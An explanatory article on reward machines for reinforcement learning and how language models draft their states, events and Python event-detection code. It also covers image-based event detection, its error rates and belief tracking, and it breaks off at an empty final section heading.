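# Language models that write reward machines and task automata for reinforcement learning agents

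## What a reward machine is and why language models are asked to write one

A reward machine is a small finite-state automaton that tracks how far a reinforcement learning agent has got with a task and gives a reward when the agent advances. The automaton is a set of nodes connected by arrows. One node is current at any moment, and each arrow is labelled with an event that moves the automaton from the current node to the next. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and at first experts designed every one by hand. Since 2022, researchers have used large language models to draft automata of this kind from a short description of the task in plain English.

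Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state s and takes an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number r, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't know the probabilities or the reward function in advance, so it has to take actions and observe the results.

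Somebody has to program the reward, and the obvious program gives 1 when the task is finished and 0 at every other step. This is called a sparse reward, and it is easy to program correctly but hard to learn from. In DoorKey, a puzzle from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square in the next room. An untrained agent moves mostly at random, so it has to complete all of these steps by luck before it receives any reward, and until then it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

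### Rewards that depend on the past

In some tasks, an agent's reward depends on what it did earlier as well as on its present situation. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12 by 9 grid representing an office floor, where the environment state is only the agent's position. The agent receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and bringing it to an office. If it starts at square (4, 6), it can step left to the coffee at (3, 6), step back, and go down twice, to (4, 5) and then to the office at (4, 4), where it receives the reward. If it had gone straight down from the start, its last step would also have been from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it would have received nothing because it had no coffee.

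A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Standard algorithms assume a Markovian reward, but the coffee reward is non-Markovian. Q-learning, for instance, keeps one value estimate for each pair of state and action, so it would have to give "go down from (4, 5)" the same value whether or not the agent has the coffee. We could give the agent its whole history instead, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With four moves to choose from, there are over a million ten-step sequences of moves. The only part of the history that matters here is whether the agent has fetched the coffee yet, and a reward machine can store that one bit and drop the rest.

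### The formal definition

A reward machine reacts to events, which are true-or-false statements about the environment such as "the agent is at the coffee". Many papers call them propositions. The work with language models mostly uses machines that pay a plain number on each transition, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call simple reward machines. Such a machine has these parts:

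- U, a finite set of machine states. A machine state records progress so far and is distinct from the state of the environment.
- u₀, the machine state in which every episode begins, and F, a set of terminal states that end it. F can be empty if the task never ends.
- P, the event vocabulary: all the events to which the machine may refer.
- δ, the transition function. If u is the current machine state and σ is the set of events that hold at this step, δ(u, σ) is the next machine state.
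- ρ, the reward function. ρ(u, σ) is the number that the machine pays at this step.

The machine receives information about the environment only through a labelling function L, which maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that hold. L may be a few lines of code or a neural network that classifies camera images. The sequence of sets that L produces over one episode is called a trace. The successful coffee run above, counting the starting square, has the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}.

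Definitions vary between papers. In the 2018 version, the reward depends on a pair of machine states. In the general model of the 2020 version, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, each machine state outputs a whole reward function. This helps when, for example, a robot should also receive a small penalty at every step for the force it puts on its joints. Some papers count the labelling function as part of the machine, and others keep it outside. This difference matters because a machine with perfect states and transitions still gives rewards at the wrong moments if the labelling function is wrong. A report that a language model wrote a "correct" machine may or may not cover event detection.

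If the agent also observes the machine state u, it can treat the pair (s, u) as its state. When it takes action a and lands in s′, the reward is ρ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and the next machine state is u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The pair (s′, u′) follows with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine state that δ prescribes, and with probability 0 otherwise. Nothing here depends on earlier steps, so the reward is Markovian over pairs, although it was not Markovian over environment states. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any policy earns the same expected return in this paired process as in the original task, so an ordinary algorithm can train on the pairs and keep any convergence guarantee it has. The state space does grow. With one machine state for "no coffee yet" and one for "coffee in hand", the 108 squares of the office floor become 216 pairs, which is still far fewer than a million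 histories.

A machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express any rule that classifies histories using a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. These rules include orderings, loops (patrol four rooms repeatedly) and prohibitions (deliver the coffee without stepping on a decoration). The machine cannot count without limit because it has a finite number of states. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) still lists counting among the limits of its system.

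### The DoorKey machine

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a reward machine for DoorKey. It has four states, u0 to u3, and four arrows that do anything:

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no key) | has_key | u1 | 0.2 |
| u1 (key in hand) | is_door_in_env_open | u2 | 0.3 |
| u1 (key in hand) | not_has_key | u0 | −0.2 |
| u2 (door opened) | at_goal | u3 (finished) | 1.0 |

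In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The explanations in brackets are for human readers and don't appear in the printed machine, which has only the state names.

GPT-4o also wrote the labelling function, as four short Python functions with the same names as the events. has_key checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key", and not_has_key is its negation. is_door_in_env_open scans every square of the grid for an open door, and at_goal checks the object on the agent's square.

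Here is one trace, squeezed into eight steps, in which a clumsy agent drops the key once:

| Step | What the agent does | Events that hold | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks towards the key | not_has_key | u0 | 0 |
| 2 | picks up the key | has_key | u1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | drops it | not_has_key | u0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | picks it up again | has_key | u1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | walks to the door | has_key | u1 | 0 |
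| 6 | opens the door | has_key, is_door_in_env_open | u2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | walks through | has_key, is_door_in_env_open | u2 | 0 |
| 8 | reaches the green square | has_key, is_door_in_env_open, at_goal | u3 | 1.0 |

Without discounting, the machine's rewards total 1.5. Creus Castanver and colleagues add these to the environment's own reward of 1 for reaching the green square, so the agent trains on a total of 2.5. With the environment's sparse reward alone, the agent would have received seven zeros and a 1.

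The event has_key is true at both step 4 and step 5, but the machine gives no reward at step 5 because u1 has no arrow for that event. A program that gave a reward of 0.2 whenever has_key was true would give it at every step, and an agent could do well by standing still with the key. A careful programmer would avoid this by storing a variable that records whether the reward has already been given. In a reward machine, the state explicitly records this, so a reader can find it.

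The arrows out of u1 could conflict if the door were open and the agent lacked the key at the same step, and the printed machine has no rule for that case. The omission is harmless in DoorKey, because one action can drop the key or open the door but not both, and the machine leaves u1 once the door opens. It might matter in another task.

DoorKey needs a reward machine less than the coffee task does. Whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open are facts about the current environment, so one can nearly always infer the machine state without any history. The exception is when the agent opens the door and shuts it again, because the machine stays in u2. The machine mainly adds intermediate rewards here, so success on DoorKey is good evidence that rewarding progress helps but rather weak evidence about memory.

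### Automata that pay, judge or act

Papers in this area use the word "automaton" for three different things. Several of these papers share authors and vocabulary, so it is easy to apply a result where it does not hold.

A reward machine outputs numerical rewards. The agent trains on these rewards and has to discover which actions lead to them. For example, the DoorKey machine doesn't specify how to reach the key.

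In its simplest form, a task automaton reads a trace and accepts it if the events complete the task. Removing the rewards from the DoorKey machine and marking u3 as the accepting state would turn it into a task automaton. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes a task automaton. The algorithm then infers the reward machine from the rewards the environment gives, using the automaton to narrow the search. The automaton must be compatible with the true reward machine, which means it must accept every trace on whose last step the machine gives a positive reward. This condition suits a sparse reward. It fails for the DoorKey machine, which gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, because an automaton that tests for completion would reject a trace that ends there.

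A controller outputs actions and contains no rewards. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) turns a language model's step-by-step instructions for tasks such as crossing the road into an automaton of this kind. Each arrow in the automaton carries a condition and an action, and if the condition holds, the agent may take the action and move to the next node. A node can offer several options. A controller for DoorKey might have an arrow meaning "if you have the key, go to the door". The agent acts by following the arrows, so the automaton is its policy.

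The distinction between a controller and a reward machine matters most for safety claims. A proof that a controller never permits crossing on a red light means that the agent will not cross on red, if the sensors work. The same proof about a reward machine shows only that crossing on red never earns the reward, so a half-trained agent may still cross.

### From hand-drawn machines to language models

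The idea of rewarding an agent for a whole course of behaviour is older than reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite work from 1996 that specified rewards in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "A eventually, and never B before A". A popular method was to translate the formula into an automaton and reward the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state.

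The 2018 paper started from the observation that a person has to program the reward function anyway, yet the agent usually gets it as a black box that returns one number at a time. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed showing the agent the function's internal structure, which lets it reuse its experience. For example, if the agent reaches the office before it has found any coffee, it gets no reward, but it can still learn how to get to the office, which it will need to do later. The algorithm can make this update because it can compute the reward the machine would have given in the state where the agent already has coffee.

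All this requires somebody to write the machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes writing the automaton by hand as a bottleneck, laborious and prone to specification errors that can lead to unintended robot behaviour. Creus Castanver and colleagues also say that reward machines have been confined to narrow applications because experts must design them. From 2019, researchers developed algorithms that learn the machine from the agent's traces, but most of these assume a working labelling function. As Parac and Ardon observe, a user of reward machines has to engineer both the automaton and the labelling function, and the labelling function often needs access to the internals of a simulator, which a robot in the real world does not have.

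A language model looks like a natural replacement for the expert because it can read a task description written for people, has common knowledge about things like keys and doors, and can write code. The same abilities let it skip the automaton and write reward code, an ordinary program that computes the reward at each step, and other researchers have taken that route. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that a reward machine is inherently more structured and easier to verify than a single reward function. That is plausible for a machine with four states, but it needs evidence from people actually checking machines. An expert may also forget to penalise an undesirable side effect, which the agent will then produce, and Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines in general do not solve this problem. A language model can make the same omission.

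Writing a reward machine involves choosing the events, writing the labelling function, laying out the states and transitions, and setting the rewards. A language model can do any or all of these. For DoorKey, GPT-4o did all four. The first prompt contained a sentence describing the mission, a list of the objects, the available actions, and instructions to write a compact machine with denser rewards. The events had to be conditions on the environment, with valid Python names. The second prompt contained the finished machine, the simulator attributes that the code could use, and instructions to write one function per event. People still supplied those attributes, which required knowing the simulator.

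Other systems split the work differently. In Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues' system, the environment determines the rewards. In Parac and Ardon's system, a language model proposes the events and the automaton. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then acts as the labelling function by answering questions such as whether a drawer in the picture is open.

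## Choosing the events and writing code that detects them

A reward machine reacts only to the events in its vocabulary, so that vocabulary limits what the machine can reward. If two runs produce the same set of events at every step, the machine treats them alike, however many states it has.

If the vocabulary for DoorKey contained only "the agent has just picked up the key", "a door is open" and "the agent is at the goal", a reward machine could not detect that the agent had dropped the key. One agent might pick up the key and carry it towards the door, while another picks it up, drops it and wanders off. After the pickup, both traces would continue with empty sets, so no machine over these events could take back the second agent's reward without also taking back the first's. This kind of omission happened in practice with UnlockPickup, a related MiniGrid level. The first machine that Creus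 Castanyer and colleagues got from the language model did not account for the agent dropping the key, and a person had to point this out.

Parac and colleagues state the general condition that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. This means that two histories with the same trace λ and the same final environment state s must earn the same reward, which can then be written as r(λ, s). The labels for a simple reward machine must preserve more, because its rewards depend on λ alone.

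*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which the labels are inadequate. The task is again to fetch coffee and take it to the office, but the agent's estimated labelling function also marks a wrong square as the office. On one run, the agent passes that square before reaching the real office, so it observes "office" twice, with a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second. No reward machine can encode the reward over these labels, because they don't distinguish the office from the other square.

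A missing event does not always prevent the agent from learning the task. In BlockedUnlockPickup, a ball blocks a locked door, and the agent has to move the ball, fetch a key, unlock the door and pick up a box. GPT-4o's reward machine gives a reward of 0.2 when the agent picks up the ball, but it has no event for where the ball ends up, so an agent could put the ball back in front of the door and keep the reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' agent still learned to solve the level, presumably because the later rewards require an open path.

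### The price of a large vocabulary

Including every event that might matter, to avoid gaps, can produce a very large number of labels. Each event is either true or false, so k events give 2^k possible labels. The office grid has eight events (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations), which give 256 labels. Twenty events would give more than a million.

The number of possible labels doubles with each added event, but this makes little difference to a person or language model writing a machine directly. An arrow can carry a formula such as "office and not decoration", which covers many labels at once, and an "else" arrow can cover the rest. The growth is a problem for algorithms that have to search for a machine. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues turn the search into a logic puzzle with one true-or-false variable for every combination of machine state, label and next machine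 state. With four machine states, five events require 4 × 32 × 4 = 512 variables for the transitions alone, and ten events require 16,384.

Other encodings grow more slowly. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) builds on a logic-programming method in which the number of candidate rules grows in proportion to the number of events and to the square of the number of machine states. It reports that learning still soon becomes infeasible as either number increases. Tasks that depend on properties of objects increase both. For the task "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal", an ordinary reward machine needs an event for each checkpoint and a state for each subset of yellow checkpoints that the agent may have visited so far, which means four states for two yellow checkpoints and 1,024 for ten. *FORM* instead lets an arrow carry a formula such as "every yellow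 checkpoint" and tests it against a record of everything observed since the machine entered its current state.

2^k is an upper limit, because many labels are physically impossible. GeoGrid, one of Parac and Ardon's test environments, is an 8 by 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. The expert's vocabulary has five events, one for each colour and shape, which gives 32 labels. Only seven can occur, because the agent stands either on nothing or on one of the six objects. Parac and Ardon write such constraints into the prompt. A small vocabulary also limits the size of the table their system uses to handle wrong detections, which has an entry for every pair of machine states and every possible label. Each additional event also needs its own detector, which may be wrong.

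### Where the events come from

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues choose the events before they prompt the language model. In the main example for their system, LARL-RM, an autonomous car has to reach intersection J, turn right and continue to intersection b. There are five events: the car is at J, the car is at b, the light is green (g), another car is in the way (c), and a pedestrian is in the way (p). They first tell OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as an expert in American traffic rules and ask it how to make a right turn. The output is ordinary driving advice to get into the right-hand lane, signal, and check for traffic and pedestrians. They then list the available events and actions and ask the model to map each step onto them. In a further prompt, they ask for the states and transitions. The resulting automaton advances on J ∧ g ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p, meaning that the car is at J, the light is green,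 and no other car or pedestrian is in the way.

The mapping drops the advice to signal because the list has no event for it and the only actions are up, down, left, right and stay. This is harmless here, but the mapping would also drop an important step if the list had no event for it. The advantage of using the list is that the environment already detects every event on it. The automaton also uses the same events as the environment's true reward machine, so the algorithm can check it against the rewards the agent receives. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues describe a second kind of prompt, MixedR, which needs no list. It gives the model example automata with descriptions, which need not relate to the task, and the model supplies the events itself. The environment must still report those events, or the automaton will never change state.

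In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' system, ARM-FM, the language model writes new events for each task, so the events suit the task and no expert has to foresee them. A second prompt makes a language model act as critic, with instructions that include checking the events for missing edge cases. The critic does not always find them. In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches side rooms for a key, the first machine gave too few rewards until a person suggested treating crossing doors or entering new rooms as progress. The final vocabulary includes "on the purple door without a key" and "on the purple door with a key".

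Separate vocabularies can also give the same event different names. GPT-4o's event for holding a key is has_key in DoorKey and got_key in KeyCorridor, and its event for not holding one is not_has_key in DoorKey and no_key in BlockedUnlockPickup. The code behind each pair performs the same check, but a program that combined machines from different levels would first have to detect this. ARM-FM does not need a shared vocabulary to transfer skills between tasks, because the agent receives a numerical encoding of a sentence that describes the current machine state, and similar sentences have similar encodings.

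Parac and Ardon derive one vocabulary from all the tasks in an environment together. Their prompt contains a description of the scene and the full list of tasks, and it asks for events with these properties:

- An event describes something a task mentions directly, either an action to complete or a condition to reach or avoid. Preconditions that no task mentions stay out.
- The events distinguish exactly the objects and attributes that the tasks distinguish.
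- No event counts anything, because tracking progress is the machine's job.
- No event is the negation of another.

Pooling the tasks can supply events that one task needs but would not produce on its own. In OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm works with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. One task is to open the drawer and the window. Under the rule about preconditions, that task alone would give no event for the locks, although the arm cannot open a locked drawer. Another task asks the robot to re-engage both locks, so the shared vocabulary contains them, and the machine for the opening task can include unlocking as a stage. If no task had mentioned the locks, the machine could not have represented this stage.

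To test the procedure, Parac and Ardon ran it ten times with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and compared the results with an expert's vocabulary. The two vocabularies could name and divide events differently. In GeoGrid, for instance, the model might propose six events such as "on the red circle" where the expert had three colours and two shapes. To make them comparable, the same model translated each generated event into a formula over the expert's events, here "red and circle". In every run, in all three environments, the generated vocabulary could express every event that the tasks required. The model also used all but one of the 173 generated events in at least one of the machines it later wrote.

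This is a strong result for a fairly easy version of the problem. The tasks name their objects ("go to a red triangle, then a green triangle"), and the scene description lists the colours and shapes or explains that a red button means a lock is engaged. With a request like "tidy the kitchen", the model would have to work out far more itself. The translation step also relied on the model under test. When Parac and Ardon trained agents, they used the expert's events and machines, so their training results do not show how well an agent learns with a generated vocabulary.

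### Lasting conditions and momentary events

Parac and Ardon call an event lasting if it stays true until something changes it, and momentary if it is true only at the step when it happens. "The agent is holding a key" is lasting, while "the agent has just picked up a key" is momentary, so they produce different traces. The events in OGBench-Scene are lasting. For example, an open drawer stays open until someone closes it. In MiniWorld-Pickup, a 3D room with coloured boxes and balls, the events are momentary. "A red object was just picked up" is true for one step, after which the object is gone from the room.

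Suppose a two-state machine is written for one kind of event but receives the other. It moves from u0 to u1 when its key event is true and back to u0, with a penalty, when the event is false.

| Step | What the agent does | "Holding a key" | Machine state | "Just picked up a key" | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up the key | true | u1 | true | u1 |
| 2 | walks towards the door | true | u1 | false | u0, penalty |
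| 3 | walks on | true | u1 | false | u0 |
| 4 | drops the key | false | u0, penalty | false | u0 |
| 5 | picks it up again | true | u1 | true | u1 |

The states and arrows are the same in both cases, but the machine tracks the key correctly only with the lasting event. With the momentary one, it penalises the agent for carrying the key to the door, and the agent can get back to u1 only by dropping the key and picking it up again. To track the key with momentary events, the machine needs a separate event for dropping it, and the arrow back to u0 must use that event.

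The opposite mistake makes a machine advance too soon. For the task "pick up two balls", one might write two arrows in a row, each with the event "ball". This works if "ball" means that the agent has just picked one up. If it means that the agent is holding a ball, the event is still true at the next step, and the machine counts the first ball twice. Formulas that combine events can also fail. An arrow with the formula "drawer open and window open" works if both conditions last, but if the events mean "just opened", the robot would have to open both in the same step.

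Parac and Ardon deal with this by instructing the model, when it writes the machine, to add arrows back to earlier states for lasting conditions that can become false again, but not for momentary events. They also instruct it to merge consecutive arrows that carry the same formula. Merging makes sense for lasting conditions, since the second arrow would fire one step after the first. But for momentary events, it would reduce "pick up two balls" to "pick up one ball" unless the arrows distinguished the balls by colour.

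Parac and Ardon also have the model classify every event as lasting or momentary, but they do so to estimate which labels are likely in each machine state. The estimates matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs, and the one failure was a formatting error, so the model evidently classified the events correctly. But Parac and Ardon had already told the model in the prompt that standing on an object is momentary and that locks, drawers and the cube's location are lasting.

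### Detecting events with Python

Someone then has to connect the events to the environment. ARM-FM does this with short Python functions, whose form largely follows from the rules in its prompts. Events must be Boolean predicates, meaning conditions of the environment that are either true or false, and raw actions cannot serve as events. The second rule matters because MiniGrid's agent can take the action "pickup" when there is nothing in front of it, and a machine that reacted to the action would reward the failed attempt.

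The code prompt requires exactly one function per event, with the same name as the event so that the training program can look it up. Each function receives only the simulator object, env, and may use only the contents of any square, the agent's position and direction, the object the agent is carrying, and the size of the grid. The prompt also forbids comments, which keeps the output clean but leaves a human reader with only the function's name to explain what it is meant to detect.

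For DoorKey, GPT-4o's four functions are correct, but each takes something for granted:

| Function | What it reads | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| has_key | the object the agent is carrying | any key will open the door |
| not_has_key | the same object | the machine ignores it before the first pickup |
| is_door_in_env_open | every square of the grid | there is only one door |
| at_goal | the object on the agent's square | any goal square will do |

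The body of has_key is a single condition, `env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"`. The first half prevents a crash when the agent's hands are empty, because env.carrying is then None, which has no type. Parac and Ardon's rules would exclude not_has_key as redundant, since their arrows can include "not". In ARM-FM's format, each arrow has one named event, so the negation gets its own function.

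The function is_door_in_env_open returns True if any door in the grid is open. This works in DoorKey, which has one door, but UnlockToUnlock has two. The agent uses a yellow key to open a yellow door, finds a red key behind it, and uses that to open a red door. Suppose the machine for this level used is_door_in_env_open for both doors. The agent opens the yellow door, which correctly advances the machine, and picks up the red key. At the next step the yellow door is still open, so the function returns True and the machine gives the reward for opening the red door, which is still locked. After that, the agent gets no reward from the machine for opening the red door. A reviewer who checked the code against the function's name would not notice the problem, because the two match.

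GPT-4o avoided this problem in UnlockToUnlock by writing door_y_opened and door_r_opened, which also check the door's colour, and it split the key event in the same way. These functions assume that the level has one door of each colour. For BlockedUnlockPickup it wrote door_unlocked, which is true if any door in the grid is unlocked, so in a level with a second, unlocked door it would be true from the first step. A labelling function that is correct in one level can therefore be wrong in another, and anyone who reuses it in a new level has to check it again.

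The functions also implicitly determine whether events are lasting or momentary. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition, the labelling function receives the state before the action, the action and the state after it, so it can detect a change. ARM-FM's functions receive only the current environment and store nothing between calls, so they can detect only conditions that hold now. Despite its name, lost_y_key returns True whenever the agent is not carrying a yellow key, even if it has never had one. The machine works because its only arrow for lost_y_key leaves the state in which the agent has the key. An arrow for this event from the initial state would fire at once. ARM-FM's own prompts are inconsistent about this. Under the code-writing prompt, a function should return True if the condition holds, but under the critic's prompt, it should return True if and only if the condition becomes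 true.

Writing these functions seems to be a somewhat different skill from designing the automaton. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared open-weight models on 1,000 generated tasks, using another language model as the judge. Mistral-Small was better at producing a valid machine than at writing correct code for its events.

### What the code needs from the simulator

All of this code reads the simulator's memory. `env.carrying` is correct by definition, because the simulator uses the same variable to decide what the agent is holding. A function that reads it makes no detection errors if its logic is right. But a robot in a real kitchen has no such variable, and must infer from camera images and joint sensors whether its gripper holds a key. An agent that learns from recorded video has the same problem. Parac and Ardon make this objection to ARM-FM, saying that it builds the labelling function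 from the environment's source code.

Even in a simulator, writing the detection code takes some human work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues rewrite part of the prompt for each environment to describe its programming interface, and a model cannot write a test for a fact that the interface does not expose. In continuous environments, somebody also has to set thresholds. For Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the events include near_object and object_near_goal, but the simulator supplies positions as numbers, so somebody has to decide what distance counts as near. With a generous threshold, the machine would reward an agent that stops short of the object.

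A policy trained with ARM-FM in a simulator would need a second set of event detectors if it were moved to a real robot. The policy receives a description of the current machine state along with the observation, so the machine has to keep running after training, with event labels at every step. The new detectors would have to work from the robot's sensors and agree with the Python functions about when each event occurs. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that their framework accepts any Boolean test as a labelling function, including a question put to another model. Parac and Ardon's vision-language model is one such test, but unlike env.carrying, it can be wrong.

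## Detecting events in images and coping with wrong detections

Researchers have detected events in camera images with general vision-language models, small classifiers trained on labelled examples, and a combination of the two in which the vision-language model labels the examples. All three methods make mistakes, and one wrong detection can leave a reward machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode.

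### Asking a vision-language model

Parac and Ardon use Gemma-4-31B, the same model that writes their machines, as the labelling function. They record episodes in advance and ask the model about one event at a time. Each prompt contains a description of the scene, a question such as "Is the drawer open?", one picture where the answer is yes, one where it is no, and then the frames of the episode. For each frame, the model must briefly describe the visual evidence before it outputs a 1 or a 0.

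The reward machine tracks progress, so the model only has to detect what is visible now, such as the agent standing on a red object.

Momentary events need a different question, because no single image shows that the agent has just picked something up. In MiniWorld-Pickup, Parac and Ardon show Gemma the whole episode and ask at which frame the red box disappears. They tell it in the prompt that a box hasn't disappeared if the agent has merely turned away from it. They then match Gemma's answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames.

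Labelling the events took about 30 GPU-hours for GeoGrid, 70 for the robot scenes and 125 for MiniWorld-Pickup. Each environment needs labelling only once, because every task in it can use the same labels. In the robot scenes, Gemma labels only every tenth frame, and interpolation fills in the rest.

People still supply some knowledge through the scene description, such as that a red handle means a lock is engaged and that the cube is inside the drawer if it isn't visible. Parac and Ardon also re-rendered the robot images from stored simulator states at a higher resolution and made the robot arm transparent. The arm would often block a real camera's view.

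### Training a classifier

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), Li, Klassen and colleagues trained a neural network to detect events. Each training example pairs an environment state with the correct true-or-false value of every event. For GeoGrid, they used 5,000 trajectories of 100 random moves each. For DrawerWorld, a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes, they operated the robot by hand for 350 trajectories and deliberately included failed grips and dropped boxes. A handwritten labelling function supplied the correct values, although they suggest crowd workers could do this instead.

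The examples need to cover the situations the agent may encounter, but they don't need to show whole tasks. No DrawerWorld trajectory involved deliberately handling more than one box, yet an agent trained with this classifier and extra rewards for getting closer to each event learned to pick up all three boxes in order. The reward machine specified the order, so the classifier only had to recognise each pickup.

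These inputs were much easier to classify than camera images. In DrawerWorld, the network receives the positions of the objects and the gripper as numbers, and GeoGrid's "images" directly encode the colour and shape in each square. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the method would detect events in photographs. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* also treats every prediction as correct when it updates the machine.

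Parac and Ardon combine the two approaches by training a small image classifier on Gemma's labels, a technique called distillation, because querying Gemma at every step of live training would take too much computation. In GeoGrid, the classifier's accuracy was 100.0% after rounding, compared with Gemma's 99.6%, presumably because Gemma's few errors had no pattern for the classifier to learn. In the robot scenes, accuracy on "drawer open" rose from 74.6% to 81.7%, but accuracy on "window open" fell slightly, from 59.0% to 58.3%, which may be because the classifier copies Gemma's errors when they are consistent.

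### Accuracy, precision and recall

The table gives Gemma's results before distillation, as percentages. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real occurrences that the model detects.

| Event | Frames where it holds | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: all events | 6.3 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 98.9 |
| GeoGrid: on a circle | 4.3 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 98.7 |
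| Robot: drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Robot: drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 |
| Robot: window open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: all events | 1.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |

Accuracy is misleading for rare events. On average, a pickup event holds in only 1% of frames, so a program that always output "no" would be 99% accurate without detecting any pickups. Gemma's precision and recall show that it detects pickups well. In GeoGrid, detection of "on a circle" is 99.4% accurate, but about one in nine detections is false.

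Gemma is right about the window in 59.0% of frames, fewer than the 63.9% it would get right by always answering "not open". The table implies that it answers "open" for 40% of the frames in which the window is fully open and for about 30% of those in which it isn't, so a "yes" is very weak evidence that the window is fully open. The question may contribute to the errors, because a partly open window counts as a "no". Gemma does far better on the locks, which it can judge by colour.

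Parac and colleagues calculate why even a good detector is unreliable when it reports a rare event. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, and that 2 of the 108 squares in the office have coffee. If the agent visits every square once, the sensor will make on average 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones. So when it detects coffee, there is only a 65% chance that coffee is there.

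### How errors accumulate

Gemma's labels for "on a blue object" in GeoGrid are 99.7% accurate, and their false alarm rate works out at about 0.3% per frame. If the machine is waiting for a blue object and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of no false alarms in 100 steps is 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, so the chance of at least one false transition is 26%. Over 500 steps, it rises to 78%.

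Whether a reward machine recovers from a wrong detection depends on its transitions. In the DoorKey machine, a false has_key moves the machine from u0 to u1 and gives a reward of 0.2, but a correct not_has_key at the next step moves it back and subtracts the 0.2. A false is_door_in_env_open moves it from u1 to u2, which has no transition back, so the machine stays in u2 until the agent reaches the green square, even though the door is still locked. Missed detections matter less for lasting conditions, which can still be detected at the next step, than for momentary events, which are over by then.

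A machine that is correct with perfect labels may also work poorly with noisy ones. Parac and colleagues tested a handcrafted machine for the coffee task that can jump from the start to the finish if coffee and office are both true at the same step. When several sensors were noisy, the probability that the task was finished grew over the episode and could end the episode too early. A machine that their algorithm learned from noisy traces built up this probability more slowly and performed better.

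### Keeping a probability for each machine state

Instead of committing to one machine state, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over all of them. Let b(u) be the probability that the machine is in state u, and let o be the set of events that the detector reports at this step. Parac and Ardon's update is:

b_new(u′) = (1/Z) · Σ_u b(u) · Σ_σ P(σ | u) · P(o | σ), where the inner sum covers the sets σ for which δ(u, σ) = u′

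The formula covers every possible set of true events σ that would take the machine from u to u′. P(σ | u) is the prior probability that these events hold when the machine is in u. P(o | σ) is the probability that the detector would report o if σ were true. It is a product of one factor per event, computed from the detector's true positive rate (how often it detects an event that holds) and its false positive rate (how often it reports an event that doesn't hold). Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

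Take a machine with two states, u0 for "no coffee yet" and u1 for "has had coffee", which it never leaves. At each step, the prior probability of coffee is 0.1. The detector has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The agent starts in u0 for certain, and the detector reports coffee:

- The weight for u1 is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- The weight for u0 is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- Dividing by the total, 0.135, gives a probability of 2/3 for u1 and 1/3 for u0.

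A machine that treated every detection as correct would have moved to u1 with certainty. If the detector had reported nothing, the weights would have been 0.01 and 0.855, giving u1 a probability of about 1%.

The agent receives a belief over machine states as input instead of a single state. Its reward from the machine is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far, so an uncertain detection earns only part of the reward.

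The prior can also rule out impossible detections. Every object in GeoGrid has both a colour and a shape. In one of Parac and Ardon's examples, the task is to reach a red object, and the detector reports "red" without a shape. With the same error rates as above, 94% of the belief stays on the initial state. If the detector reports "red" and "circle" together, 84% of the belief moves to the finished state.

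The language model writes this prior. For each machine state and each lasting event, it answers whether the event is true when the machine enters that state and whether a single action could change it. Parac and Ardon convert the answers into probabilities at or close to 0 or 1. They also instruct the model to add machine states for physical preconditions, such as unlocking a drawer before opening it. A false detection of "drawer open" then can't complete the task while the machine is in a state where the drawer is still locked.

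### How much the belief helps

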